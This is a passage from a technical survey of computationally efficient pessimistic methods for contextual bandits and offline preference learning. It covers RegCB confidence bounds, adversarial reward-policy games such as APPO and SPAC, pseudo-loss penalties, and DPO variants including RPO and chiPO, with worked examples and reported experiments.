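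Krishnamurthy and colleagues handle such classes by moving the artificial label as well. In this example, a label of 0.35 with a large enough weight does select 0.4. Their procedure keeps an interval that contains the true bound, places the label at its midpoint, runs a binary search over weights, and uses the results to shrink the interval. Each round may shrink it by only α², so the procedure can take on the order of (1/α²) log(1/α) calls. At α = 0.01 that is roughly 100,000 calls, against at most 18 in the convex example. Foster and colleagues report only O(1/α) calls for this method, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues' theorem gives the larger figure. Zhu also uses the larger figure, and so does *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022), which assumes a regression oracle over neural networks.

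The 2017 theorem is also less precise. It places the answer between the bounds for margins ζ and 4ζ, plus an error of about 1.7α. For the response with four scores, any lower bound from 0.08 to 0.35 would satisfy the theorem.

### The 2018 experiments

Foster and colleagues built two bandit algorithms, called RegCB, on these bounds. The optimistic version picks the action with the highest upper bound. The elimination version picks at random among the actions whose upper bound is at least as high as every action's lower bound.

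They started with two web-search ranking datasets and eight classification datasets, and made a noisy copy of each classification dataset, for 18 in all. The datasets contain the reward of every action, but the learner saw only the reward of the action it chose. The researchers fitted both linear functions and boosted regression trees. They compared RegCB with three alternatives:

- ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one
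- ILTCB, which relies on a cost-sensitive classification oracle
- Bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting on resampled data

With regression trees, RegCB beat ε-greedy and ILTCB in the aggregate results. It sometimes lost to Bootstrap, mostly on noisy data and by small amounts. With linear functions, it generally beat Bootstrap too. The comparison favoured the alternatives, since each used its best parameter setting at every point in training, while RegCB used one setting per dataset.

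The experiments also measured interval width. On the "letter" dataset, RegCB's intervals shrank roughly like T^(−1/3) over T rounds. Bootstrap's intervals were narrow from the start and hardly shrank, yet its rewards were poor. Foster and colleagues suggest that these intervals may not have contained the true reward. An ensemble of reward models could also produce intervals that are too narrow, because its models can agree and all be wrong.

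These results support the use of confidence bounds, but they don't test the binary search. Foster and colleagues never needed to run it, because the bounds for linear functions have a closed form. For trees, they kept the structure fixed for long stretches and recomputed only the leaf values, which also has a closed form.

Later tests used a faster approximation. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) describes an online version of RegCB that searches for the largest weight an artificial example can have before the excess error passes the limit. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports tests on 516 classification datasets, where RegCB performed best overall. About 400 of these datasets have only two actions, and a newer algorithm, AdaCB, did better than RegCB on those with three or more actions.

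The tests in the 2020 paper estimated the bounds without refitting the model, based on how far a small update would move its current prediction. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had introduced this shortcut because exact searches were too slow for larger problems. They note that one of its approximations makes the intervals too narrow, which is more dangerous for a pessimistic learner than making them too wide.

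### From scores to comparisons

Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the learner needs a bound on d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The 2020 paper proves a version of the search that bounds such differences when the data are numerical scores. It adds two artificial points, with label −1/α for the first response and +1/α for the second, each with weight α/2. Their weighted squared errors sum to d plus a constant, up to an error of at most α. The number of calls is of the same order as for a single response, but the regression oracle must fit labels as extreme as ±100 when α = 0.01.

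For Bradley–Terry data, the natural choice of artificial point is a comparison, with weight w, in which y loses to y′. The learner maximizes L(r) + w log σ(−d) and adjusts w until L(r) is ζ below its maximum. No impossible label is needed, because log σ(−d) always increases as d decreases.

In the earlier three-response example, annotators preferred A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons. If the reward of B can now take any value, adding 40 made-up losses for B leaves it with 40 wins in 140 comparisons, so the fitted difference r(B) − r(A) is log(40/100), or −0.92. At that value, the log-likelihood of the real data is 3.0 below its maximum, so with ζ = 3 the lower bound on the difference is about −0.92.

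This logistic version extends the published argument, and these papers don't prove it. The main step carries over if the reward class is convex. The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, so φ(d), now the lowest negative log-likelihood at difference d, is convex. The fitted difference satisfies −φ′(d) = wσ(d), and w again rises steadily as d falls. For rewards between 0 and R, repeating Foster and colleagues' calculation with the logistic loss gives a starting weight of (1 + e^R)ζ/α and at most ⌈log₂(2R(1 + e^R)²/α²)⌉ halvings. At α = 0.01 this is 19 halvings for R = 1 and 32 for R = 5. The 2017 proof for non-convex classes uses properties of squared error and would have to be redone for the logistic loss.

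An approach closer to the published proofs starts from the algorithm in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), which requests a comparison only when more than one action could still be the best. Its confidence set contains the preference functions whose predictions on past pairs are close, in squared distance, to those of an online regression oracle. If the class of preference functions is convex, the squared-error search should apply to this set with little change. The pair replaces the action, and the oracle's past predictions replace the scores.

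### Counting the calls

For example, suppose a learner has 1,000 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, rewards between 0 and 1, and α = 0.01. If one response per prompt serves as the baseline, the learner needs lower bounds on 15 reward differences per prompt, which takes 15,000 searches. The searches share the first fit, but each also needs one fit at the largest weight and one for each of up to 19 halvings, so the total is up to about 300,000 fits of the reward model. Computing both upper and lower bounds for all 120 pairs per prompt would take up to about 4.8 million fits.

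At an hour per fit, 300,000 fits would take 34 years of machine time. Searches can run in parallel, and each fit can start from the previous one, but every new prompt needs its own searches. If the non-convex call count also held for comparisons, the total number of fits could exceed a billion.

The fits must also be unusually exact. With 100,000 comparisons and a ζ of 50, which is about right for the 20-parameter class described earlier, the search has to detect a rise of 0.0005 in the average loss per comparison. A training error of that size would rarely matter for an ordinary reward model, but here it could send the search in the wrong direction.

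Computing confidence bounds can also take many regression calls in bandit problems. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) estimates that RegCB needs O(T^(3/2)) calls, on the order of a billion for a million rounds. The paper's algorithm avoids confidence bounds by choosing action probabilities from a single fit, and needs only O(log T) calls.

### Separate bounds or one worst reward

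Even exact bounds for every response do not solve the pessimistic problem, which is to find one plausible reward function that gives the policy as a whole a low score. The bound for each response may come from a different function, and there may be no single plausible function that scores every response as low as its bound.

Suppose a policy chooses equally among 16 responses, each with four scores averaging 0.6, and the reward class lets their rewards vary independently. If the permitted excess error is ζ = 0.25, the policy's worst-case value is 0.5375, because the worst plausible function spreads that error evenly and lowers each response's reward by 0.0625. Searching separately for each response gives a lower bound of 0.35 on each reward, and averaging these bounds gives 0.35 for the policy. No plausible function gives the policy a value that low, because assigning 0.35 to all 16 responses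 would produce an excess error of 16 × 0.25 = 4.

The average of the separate minima is never greater than the minimum of the average. Separate bounds are therefore safe, but they can make a good policy look too risky. The learner then competes well only with policies whose individual responses all have narrow intervals, whereas joint pessimism requires only that the policy's average advantage be well determined.

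A problem that Foster and colleagues constructed to make RegCB fail shows how far apart the two can be. There are N equally likely prompts, each with a good response whose reward is, say, 0.9 and a bad one whose reward is 0. The class contains the true reward function and one wrong function for each prompt. Each wrong function gives the good response 0 and the bad one 1 on its own prompt, and is correct on all the others. Until the learner has data on a prompt, it can't rule out that prompt's wrong function. The optimistic algorithm therefore picks the bad response the first time it sees each prompt, and can make N mistakes.

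The same class misleads a pessimistic learner that bounds each prompt separately. If the baseline always gives the bad response and the learner has no data yet, the good response's advantage has a lower bound of −1 on every prompt, so the learner stays with the baseline. But each wrong function is wrong about only one prompt, so with 1,000 prompts, every function in the class gives the good policy an average advantage of at least 0.898. Foster and colleagues call the construction pathological and say they did not run into such cases in their experiments.

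With a convex class and numerical scores, a single binary search can find the joint bound for a fixed policy. The search would use the pairs of extreme labels from the 2020 paper, which push almost constantly on a difference in rewards. Spreading these labels over all the responses of the policy and the baseline, in proportion to their probabilities, would push on the policy's whole advantage at once. The learner would still have to choose among policies.

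## How many calls does it take to play the policy against the worst reward?

A learner can choose a policy by playing a repeated game between a reward player and a policy player. In each round, the reward player finds the reward function that makes the current policy look worst without fitting the comparisons too badly. The policy player then shifts the policy toward the responses that this reward function scores highly. Each move is one oracle call. The number of rounds grows like 1/ε², and with the distance between the first policy and the one the learner hopes to match.

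### The two moves

As before, G(π; r) is the policy's expected advantage over the baseline under reward r. Let E(r) measure how badly r fits the data. In round t, the reward player returns

r_t = the r in the class that minimizes G(π_t; r) + E(r)/λ.

If E is the negative log-likelihood, this is a call to the biased-likelihood oracle. The penalty replaces the confidence set, so the search is unconstrained.

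The policy player then reweights the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(r_t(x, y)/β).

This is the closed-form solution of the KL-regularized objective with π_t as the reference policy, so the move takes one call to the policy-optimization oracle. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the same update for language models under the name exact mirror descent. Here β only controls the step size. A large β keeps each step small, so the policy doesn't swing between extremes as the reward changes.

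### Why the average policy is near-optimal

The policy player's regret is the amount by which a fixed target policy would have outscored the policies actually played:

Regret = average over t of [V(π_tar; r_t) − V(π_t; r_t)].

For rewards that span a range R, each update satisfies

KL(π_tar ‖ π_t) − KL(π_tar ‖ π_{t+1}) ≥ [V(π_tar; r_t) − V(π_t; r_t)]/β − R²/(8β²).

In words, whenever the target would have scored much better than the current policy, the update brings the policy closer to the target. The total distance it can close is KL(π_tar ‖ π_1). Adding up the T rounds and choosing the best β gives

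Regret ≤ R · √(KL(π_tar ‖ π_1)/(2T)).

If π_1 is uniform over A responses, the divergence is at most log A. The bound holds for any sequence of rewards, including one chosen to hurt the policy.

Let π̄ be the policy that picks one of π_1, …, π_T at random and follows it. Then for every r in the class,

G(π̄; r) + E(r)/λ
= average of [G(π_t; r) + E(r)/λ]
≥ average of [G(π_t; r_t) + E(r_t)/λ]
≥ average of [G(π_tar; r_t) + E(r_t)/λ] − Regret
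≥ min over r′ of [G(π_tar; r′) + E(r′)/λ] − Regret.

The first inequality holds because r_t is the worst reward for π_t, and the second is the definition of regret. The last holds because a minimum over the class is no larger than any term in the average. So the penalized worst case of π̄ falls below that of any target by at most the regret. If every fit misses its minimum by up to some error, the guarantee weakens by that error, not by T times that error.

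This argument doesn't need a convex reward class, but it does need the random choice of policy. Averaging the weights of T networks would not give π̄. In multi-step tasks, the learner has to draw one policy at the start of an episode and keep it to the end, as Ren and Xie (2026) specify in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*

For example, suppose the baseline always answers A, which has reward 0, and two reward functions fit the data equally well. One gives B a reward of 2 and C a reward of −1, and the other swaps them. Always answering B or always answering C could therefore be worth −1. An even mix of the two is worth 0.5 under both functions, and no policy has a better worst case. For ε = 0.05, the regret bound gives about 2,000 rounds with β = 45. Running the game for that long produces an average policy that answers B 50% of the time,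 C 48% and A 2%, with a worst-case value of about 0.47.

Convexity matters if the learner wants a single pessimistic reward function instead of a mixture of policies. In the example, optimizing one function leads to always answering B, and optimizing the other leads to always answering C. The average of the two functions gives both responses a reward of 0.5, but a non-convex class may not contain it. Even if it does, the learner needs a KL penalty to settle on the even mix, since always answering B scores just as well under the average.

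*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a reward function by reversing the order of the game, and also drops the KL penalty. Its method chooses the reward function whose best policy has the lowest value. In the example, each function's best policy has a value of 2, so the method could return the wrong function and lead to a policy worth −1, which is worse than the baseline.

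Their experiment went better than the example suggests. They used a one-billion-parameter summarization model. In each round, the policy sampled 64 responses and kept the one with the highest reward, and then the reward model took one gradient step. A policy trained on the final reward model without a KL penalty beat human-written summaries 40.8% of the time, against 7.2% for one trained the same way on the ordinary reward model. However, a policy trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so in this test the game could replace the penalty but barely improved on it.

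### The precedent in robust optimization

Solving worst-case problems with calls to an ordinary solver predates RLHF. In robust optimization, a solution must satisfy its constraints for every parameter value in an uncertainty set, which can make an easy problem much harder. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) showed that a solver for the original problem, with known parameters, is enough. An adversary updates the parameters by gradient ascent, the solver finds a solution for the current parameters, and the algorithm returns the average of these solutions. The number of solver calls is at most of order (slope × diameter)²/ε², where the slope bounds how fast the constraints change with the parameters and the diameter measures the uncertainty set.

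This method requires a convex uncertainty set. A second method allows any set, but the constraints must be linear in the parameters, and the adversary needs a "pessimization oracle" that finds the worst parameters for a given solution. The adversary calls this oracle on the sum of past rounds plus random noise. Both methods find only a feasible solution, so optimizing an objective requires an outer binary search. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) removes that search by assuming a solver that can optimize the objective.

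Ben-Tal and colleagues reverse the roles in the RLHF game above. Their adversary follows the no-regret rule, and the solver responds with any solution that meets the current constraints to within ε. Applied to RLHF, the first method would have to project reward functions onto the confidence set, the kind of search the learner is meant to avoid. The second could handle a non-convex set, but its call count grows with the set's diameter, measured by summing differences over all parameters. If the parameters are the rewards of individual responses, the diameter can grow in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the call count for exponential reweighting of the policy depends only on the logarithm of that number.

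### APPO: two calls per round

Kang and Oh's APPO (adversarial preference-based policy optimization) plays the game in tasks with H steps, where the feedback source compares whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The learner has n labeled pairs of trajectories and N unlabeled pairs, all collected by a policy μ that also serves as the baseline. APPO first fits a reward r̂ and a model of the environment's transitions by maximum likelihood. Each round then fits a value function once and updates the policy once.

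A direct version of the game would have to run each new policy to evaluate it. APPO avoids this with a standard identity. The advantage of π over μ equals the sum over steps of the expected difference between the value of π's action and the value of μ's action in the states that μ visits, which the data contain. A value function also implies a reward, which is the current value minus the expected next value. A single fit over value functions therefore both finds the worst reward and evaluates the policy.

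For the misfit, APPO uses an absolute difference on pairs of trajectories τ and τ′ from μ:

E(r) = average of |[r(τ) − r(τ′)] − [r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′)]|.

Kang and Oh considered the gap in log-likelihood instead, but found that it gives no guarantee without a multiplier tuned to the likelihood constraint. Suppose, in one dimension, that changing a reward difference by d lowers the policy's value by a·d. Near the MLE, the likelihood penalty is roughly d²/λ, so the reward player gains by moving until d = aλ/2, however many comparisons there are. That distance shrinks only if λ shrinks as data accumulate. With the absolute penalty, d/λ, the reward player gains nothing by moving once 1/λ exceeds a.

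The same reasoning shows which policies APPO is pessimistic about. Suppose a policy gives no trajectory more than C times its probability under μ. Then G(π; r) ≥ G(π; r̂) − C · E(r), so if 1/λ is at least C, the worst penalized reward is r̂. With exact fits, APPO therefore uses the plug-in estimate for policies covered this well and can lower the estimated value only of policies that are covered less well. The theorem sets 1/λ just above the coverage ratio C of the best policy, a value the learner would have to guess.

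With M reward functions and F value functions, the theorem guarantees a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, given

- T of order R²H² log A/ε² rounds
- n of order C²κ²H log(M/δ)/ε² compared pairs
- N of order R⁴H⁵ log A · log(HF/δ)/ε⁴ unlabelled pairs, plus a term of order 1/ε² for learning the transitions

The comparison count matches Zhan and colleagues' bound. The unlabelled count is higher because each policy depends on all the value functions fitted so far. After T rounds there could be F^T different policies, and the fits must be accurate for all of them. This multiplies the data requirement by T, which is of order 1/ε². If the learner can run its policies, N falls to order 1/ε², but each round needs that many fresh trajectories, so the total is still of order 1/ε⁴.

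For R = 1, H = 1, 16 actions and ε = 0.05, dropping constants gives T = 2.77/0.0025, or about 1,100 rounds. At an hour per round, these would take about 46 days. In the earlier example with 16 responses per prompt, separate confidence bounds took up to 300,000 fits.

The call count assumes that every fit succeeds. The theorem assumes an exact minimizer, but Kang and Oh acknowledge that the value-function fit is generally non-convex and rely on gradient methods to solve it. Although the game removes the constraint and the nested search, gradient descent can still fail to find the worst reward.

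Ren and Xie have since analysed a similar game that keeps the likelihood as its penalty. They assume that the class can represent the one-step value update of each of its members. They need data of order 1/ε², treating the logarithm of the number of policies as a minor factor, although it grows with T in Kang and Oh's count. To keep the game's error below the statistical error, they run at least as many rounds as there are comparisons, so 100,000 comparisons require at least 100,000 rounds. Their data only have to cover individual state–action pairs, not whole trajectories, but this is no easier for text because the state before the last token is the entire response so far.

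### The Meta-World results

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each task had one dataset of 500 comparisons and one of 1,000, with labels generated from the true rewards. The strongest baseline fits the same reward model and runs a standard offline algorithm on it. APPO had the best average rank of the five methods, 2.125 against 2.316 for this baseline, but each beat the other on eight of the 16 datasets.

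| Task | APPO, 500 / 1,000 labels | Plain reward model, 500 / 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Button press with wall | 64% / 63% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| Button press | 54% / 59% | 10% / 8% |
| Dial turn | 81% / 81% | 61% / 69% |
| Box close | 18% / 34% | 29% / 27% |
| Drawer open | 88% / 99% | 98% / 98% |
| Lever pull | 76% / 77% | 79% / 89% |
| Sweep into | 24% / 18% | 28% / 26% |
| Sweep | 27% / 17% | 87% / 88% |

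APPO had higher success rates on the wall task and dial turn than a policy trained on the true rewards, which reached 56% and 75%. APPO failed badly on sweep, and doubling the number of comparisons didn't help. These success rates are averages over five random seeds, and many vary widely between seeds.

The tested program also differs from the one in the theorem. It has no transition model, and it alternates single gradient steps on the value functions and the policy, 250,000 in all, without solving the inner fit. The results show that the adversarial loss can train useful policies, but they don't test the bound on rounds.

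### The same game with a language model

A response of 500 tokens from a 50,000-word vocabulary has H = 500 and log A = 10.8. With R still 1 and ε still 0.05, APPO's formula gives about 1.1 billion rounds. Treating the whole response as one action reduces this to 2.2 million, but each update then has to reweight complete responses.

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, replace log A with the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the initial model. Their algorithm, SPAC, uses the average negative log-likelihood as its misfit, and their theorem has 1/λ grow like √n. In its basic form, each round takes a penalized fit and an exponential update. A language model can't carry out that update exactly, so Ji and colleagues merge the two calls. The update implies that

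r_t(x, y) = β log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x,

and the last term cancels in reward differences. Substituting this into the reward fit turns it into a search for the next policy. Each round then samples one response per prompt from the current model and makes one training run similar to DPO. The run fits the comparisons while making the model's own samples less likely relative to the responses in the dataset.

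The KL divergences that Xu and colleagues measured give a sense of scale, although they come from a different model and method.

| Starting point and target | Factor multiplying R²/ε² | Rounds at R = 1, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 16 responses | 2.8 | 1,100 |
| Uniform over tokens, 500 steps | 2.7 million | 1.1 billion |
| Uniform over whole 500-token responses | 5,400 | 2.2 million |
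| Pretrained model, KL of 9 to 12 (trained with a KL penalty) | 9 to 12 | 3,700 to 4,600 |
| Pretrained model, KL of 114 (pessimistic reward, no penalty) | 114 | 46,000 |

Starting from a good model therefore saves far more rounds than any change to the update rule, but thousands of training runs are still too many for a large model. The random mixture also has to be stored, and 4,000 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter take up 56 terabytes.

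Ji and colleagues ran three rounds on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, with about 20,000 prompts in each. The model's average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 60.1 to 64.5, while DPO reached 62.0. They scored each round's model rather than the mixture. They also set 1/λ to 1 and passed the adversarial term through a log-sigmoid, because the large values in the theorem can make training unstable.

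## Can offline pessimism be had from a single training call?

The game between policy and reward takes thousands of rounds because the reward player has to respond to each new policy. One training run is enough if the learner has a formula for how wrong its estimate of any policy could be, because it can then add that possible error as a penalty and optimize once.

Such error bounds often have the form √(U(π)·s/n). Here U(π) is an average over the data that grows when π favours poorly covered responses, and s is the same for every policy. Standard trainers minimize a sum with one term per data point, and the square root of a sum does not have that form. But for any c > 0,

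√(U(π)·s/n) ≤ c·U(π) + s/(4cn).

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the learner can ignore it. The other term, c·U(π), splits into one piece per data point. However, the bound is tight only when c suits the policy that the learner is meant to match.

### A penalty inside the classification costs

Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, use a penalty of this kind for contextual bandits with numerical losses between 0 and 1. For each prompt xᵢ, a logging policy μ has chosen one action yᵢ, and the learner sees its loss ℓᵢ. The learner also knows μ's probabilities. It estimates the average loss of another policy π by inverse-probability weighting (IPW):

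R̂(π) = average over i of [π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/μ(yᵢ|xᵢ)] · ℓᵢ.

An action that μ picks one time in ten gets ten times the weight when it appears, which makes the estimate correct on average. But the estimate is noisy for actions that μ rarely picks, so a learner that minimizes R̂ alone may choose a policy that looks good only by luck.

Wang and colleagues' penalty, the pseudo-loss, is

PL(π) = average over i of Σ π(y|xᵢ)/μ(y|xᵢ),

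where the sum runs over all actions y. It is large for policies that favour actions μ rarely picks, and its expected value is at least the variance of one IPW term. In slightly simplified form, their lemma says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in a class of M policies and every c > 0 satisfy

true loss of π ≤ R̂(π) + c · PL(π) + constant · (1/c + 1/μ_min) · log(M/δ)/n,

where μ_min is the smallest probability that μ gives any action. To minimize the first two terms, the learner makes one call to a cost-sensitive classification oracle. For data point i, it gives each action y a cost of c/μ(y|xᵢ) and adds ℓᵢ/μ(yᵢ|xᵢ) to the cost of the logged action.

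Suppose μ picks action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, and the estimated losses are 0.50 and 0.45. With c = 0.01, the penalty is 0.011 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2. The totals are 0.511 and 0.55, so the learner picks action 1. This caution is reasonable with 100 data points and losses of 0 or 1, because the estimate for action 2 has a standard error of about 0.21, about four times the gap between the two estimates. The oracle has to accept large costs, though. A data point where μ picked action 2 and the loss was 1 gives action 2 a cost of 10.1.

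An older penalty, from the empirical Bernstein inequality, is √(V̂(π) log(M/δ)/n), where V̂(π) is the sample variance of the weighted losses. Apart from terms of order 1/n, this method comes within about √(Var(π) log(M/δ)/n) of any target π, while the pseudo-loss method has PL(π) in place of the variance. The empirical Bernstein guarantee is always at least as tight. In the example with losses of 0 or 1, always choosing action 2 has a variance of 4.3 and a pseudo-loss of 10. The gap is widest when losses are small, because the variance shrinks with the losses and the pseudo-loss does not depend on them.

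The tighter penalty is harder to optimize because its square root ties all the data points together, so a classification oracle can't minimize it. Gradient methods are an option, but the objective is non-convex, and they require policies with smoothly varying probabilities. That excludes policies that simply pick the action with the lowest predicted loss.

Wang and colleagues tested both penalties on four classification datasets, in 24 settings that varied the amount of data, the number of actions, the type of loss and the logging policy. The pseudo-loss did better than no penalty in 99.5% of conditions, with a median improvement of 11.7%. Where empirical Bernstein applied, its median improvement was 19.1%, but their implementation of it was about ten times slower. The pseudo-loss also works with linear regression, which empirical Bernstein can't use. When each penalty had its best configuration,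 the pseudo-loss did better in 26% of settings. In tests with continuous actions, the pseudo-loss did better than no penalty in 97.5% of conditions.

The researchers chose c and the other tuning parameters by applying the empirical Bernstein bound to half of the data, which is practical with only a few candidate policies to compare. They simulated all the bandit data from labelled datasets and didn't test deep networks.

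### Why the pseudo-loss does not suit language models

For a language model, the cost vector would need an entry for every possible response. Even if the learner could compute the sum, the penalty would have the wrong scale. When π equals the logging policy μ, every ratio in the sum is 1, so the pseudo-loss equals the number of possible responses.

The learner also needs the logging probabilities, which developers don't have when another company's model wrote the responses. The method uses the absolute loss of each action, but comparisons reveal only the differences between losses.

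Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, fix the scale by weighting each ratio by the policy's own probability. Their coefficient is

C₁(π) = the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses y from π.

It equals 1 for the reference policy, however many responses are possible. In general, it equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of how far π is from π_ref. To use this penalty with comparisons, Huang and colleagues start from the loss that direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes.

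### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Taking logarithms of the closed-form policy π_r and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) cancels from reward differences, as before. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood gives the DPO loss. With y₊ for the winner and y₋ for the loser, it is

L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)]).

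Minimizing this loss over the policies π_r, where r ranges over a reward class, is the same as fitting r by maximum likelihood and then returning the best policy for the fitted reward. DPO therefore carries out the plug-in method in one training run, without sampling responses or computing Z(x). It also shares the plug-in method's weakness, which is that the loss doesn't account for uncertainty about r.

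*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second response minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives the worst response half the time.

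### RPO: exchanging the maximum and the minimum

Liu and colleagues' remedy is regularized preference optimization (RPO). It starts from a penalized max–min problem like the one in the repeated game, with a KL term added:

max over π, min over r, of λ[G(π; r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + E(r).

As before, G is the policy's advantage over the baseline, and E is the average negative log-likelihood. The next step exchanges the maximum and the minimum. For each fixed r, the inner problem is then ordinary KL-regularized optimization, and its best value is the average of β log Z(x). This leaves

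min over r of λ[average of β log Z(x) − V(π_base; r)] + E(r).

The DPO substitution removes Z(x) here too, because β log Z(x) − r(x, y) equals −β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dropping a constant gives the RPO loss:

L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π)/n − λβ · average of log π(y|x) over baseline responses y.

The second term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the learner needs no further samples. In the three-response example, the SFT term makes the policy always give the first response.

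The exchange is valid if the reward class is compact and convex and the policy can be any distribution over the responses that π_ref can produce. The KL term then gives each reward only one best policy, so the solution of the reversed problem also solves the original one. Without convexity, the reversed problem can have a single wrong reward as its solution, as in the earlier game.

The guarantee also assumes realizability, rewards between 0 and R, and a finite coverage coefficient C for the target. With β = 1/√n and λ of order √(log(M/δ)/n), RPO satisfies

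V(π_tar; r⋆) − V(π̂; r⋆) ≤ constant · [(1 + e^R)²(C² + 1)√log(M/δ) + KL(π_tar ‖ π_ref)]/√n.

The number of comparisons needed therefore grows as C⁴/ε², while Zhan and colleagues' bound for the exact confidence set grows as C²/ε². The extra factor of C² arises because λ is set without knowing C.

RPO makes one call to a biased-likelihood oracle that searches over policies, with the SFT term as the bias. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way in about three hours on eight A100 processors. At three hours per round, the roughly 4,000 rounds of the repeated game would take about 500 days.

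The experiments compared RPO with DPO in two setups. One trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts, and the other trained a Gemma-based model on a smaller data mixture.

| Measure | Mistral: RPO / DPO | Gemma: RPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head wins on held-out prompts | 56.0% / 44.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.38 / 7.28 | 7.92 / 7.69 |
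| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, corrected for length | 23.3% / 21.2% | 15.5% / 15.4% |

All the differences favour RPO, but they are small. GPT-4 judged each model on only 150 held-out prompts, so each head-to-head win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. On school mathematics problems, a version of RPO with a length-adjusted SFT term solved 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for DPO. The two tied on a basic programming test.

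The clearest difference was in the probability of the preferred responses. It fell throughout DPO training, even though the loss is meant to favour them. It stayed notably higher under RPO, as expected from a loss that directly rewards it.

### Where the exchange fails

Huang and colleagues proved that the exchange can fail badly when the reward class is nonconvex, as it usually is with neural networks. A simple version of their example has one prompt, four responses and 1,000 comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy.

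| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under the wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

About 13.5% of the time, the data contain neither B nor C. The two reward functions then fit equally well, so the learner can't determine which rare response is good. It should still be able to do about as well as always answering A, which appears in half of the data.

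If DPO happens to select the wrong function, then with β = 0.05 its policy answers C 96% of the time and has a value of 0.02, whereas always answering A has a value of 0.5. The SFT term doesn't help, because the problem is symmetric in B and C and the term has the same value for both functions. RPO can therefore return the same policy as DPO.

A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, which gives A, B and C a reward of 0.5 each. RPO would choose this average and answer A 99.8% of the time. The exact max–min problem can be solved without the average, since it ranks policies by their worst case across the two functions.

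A larger β reduces the damage but keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which answers D half the time. In the bad case, DPO does best at β of about 0.145, and it still loses 0.03 compared with always answering A. Using a two-prompt version of the problem, Huang and colleagues proved that, with constant probability, RPO loses at least on the order of 1/log n for any β and λ. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only halves this bound.

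### χPO: changing the link function

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with φ(z) = z + log z:

L_χPO(π) = −Σ log σ(clip[βφ(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − βφ(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))]).

The clip keeps the reward difference between −2R and 2R. The new link comes from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the sum of the two divergences satisfies

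r(x, y) = βφ(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x,

and the last term cancels from comparisons just as Z(x) did. With the χ² penalty alone, the best policy could give some responses zero probability, and the equation would fail for them. The KL penalty prevents this, and even a small amount of it is enough.

The added z matters for responses that the policy makes much more likely. Under a KL penalty, a reward advantage of R can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^(R/β), which is about 485 million at R = 1 and β = 0.05. Under χPO, the factor is at most 1 + R/β, which is 21 at the same values. In the four-response problem with β = 0.05, χPO answers A 99.4% of the time and C 0.5%, even when it selects the wrong reward function. It loses about 0.003 compared with always answering A, a tenth of what DPO loses at DPO's best β.

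The proof uses the inequality from the start of this section. Every policy has an implicit reward, βφ(π/π_ref), and each policy is the best one for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty. Let ε_fit be the root-mean-square error of χPO's implicit reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from another policy π is at most about √C₁(π) · ε_fit, and this in turn is at most

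β · C₁(π) + ε_fit²/(4β).

Up to constants, the first term is the χ² penalty that the policy already incurs. A policy can't gain much by exploiting errors in its implicit reward, because moving to where the errors are large incurs a penalty at least as large as the gain.

The theorem requires the policy class to contain the best policy for r⋆ under the mixed penalty, and implicit rewards with a range of order R. Both responses in each comparison must come from π_ref, and annotators must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The class need not be convex. With M policies in the class, χPO then satisfies

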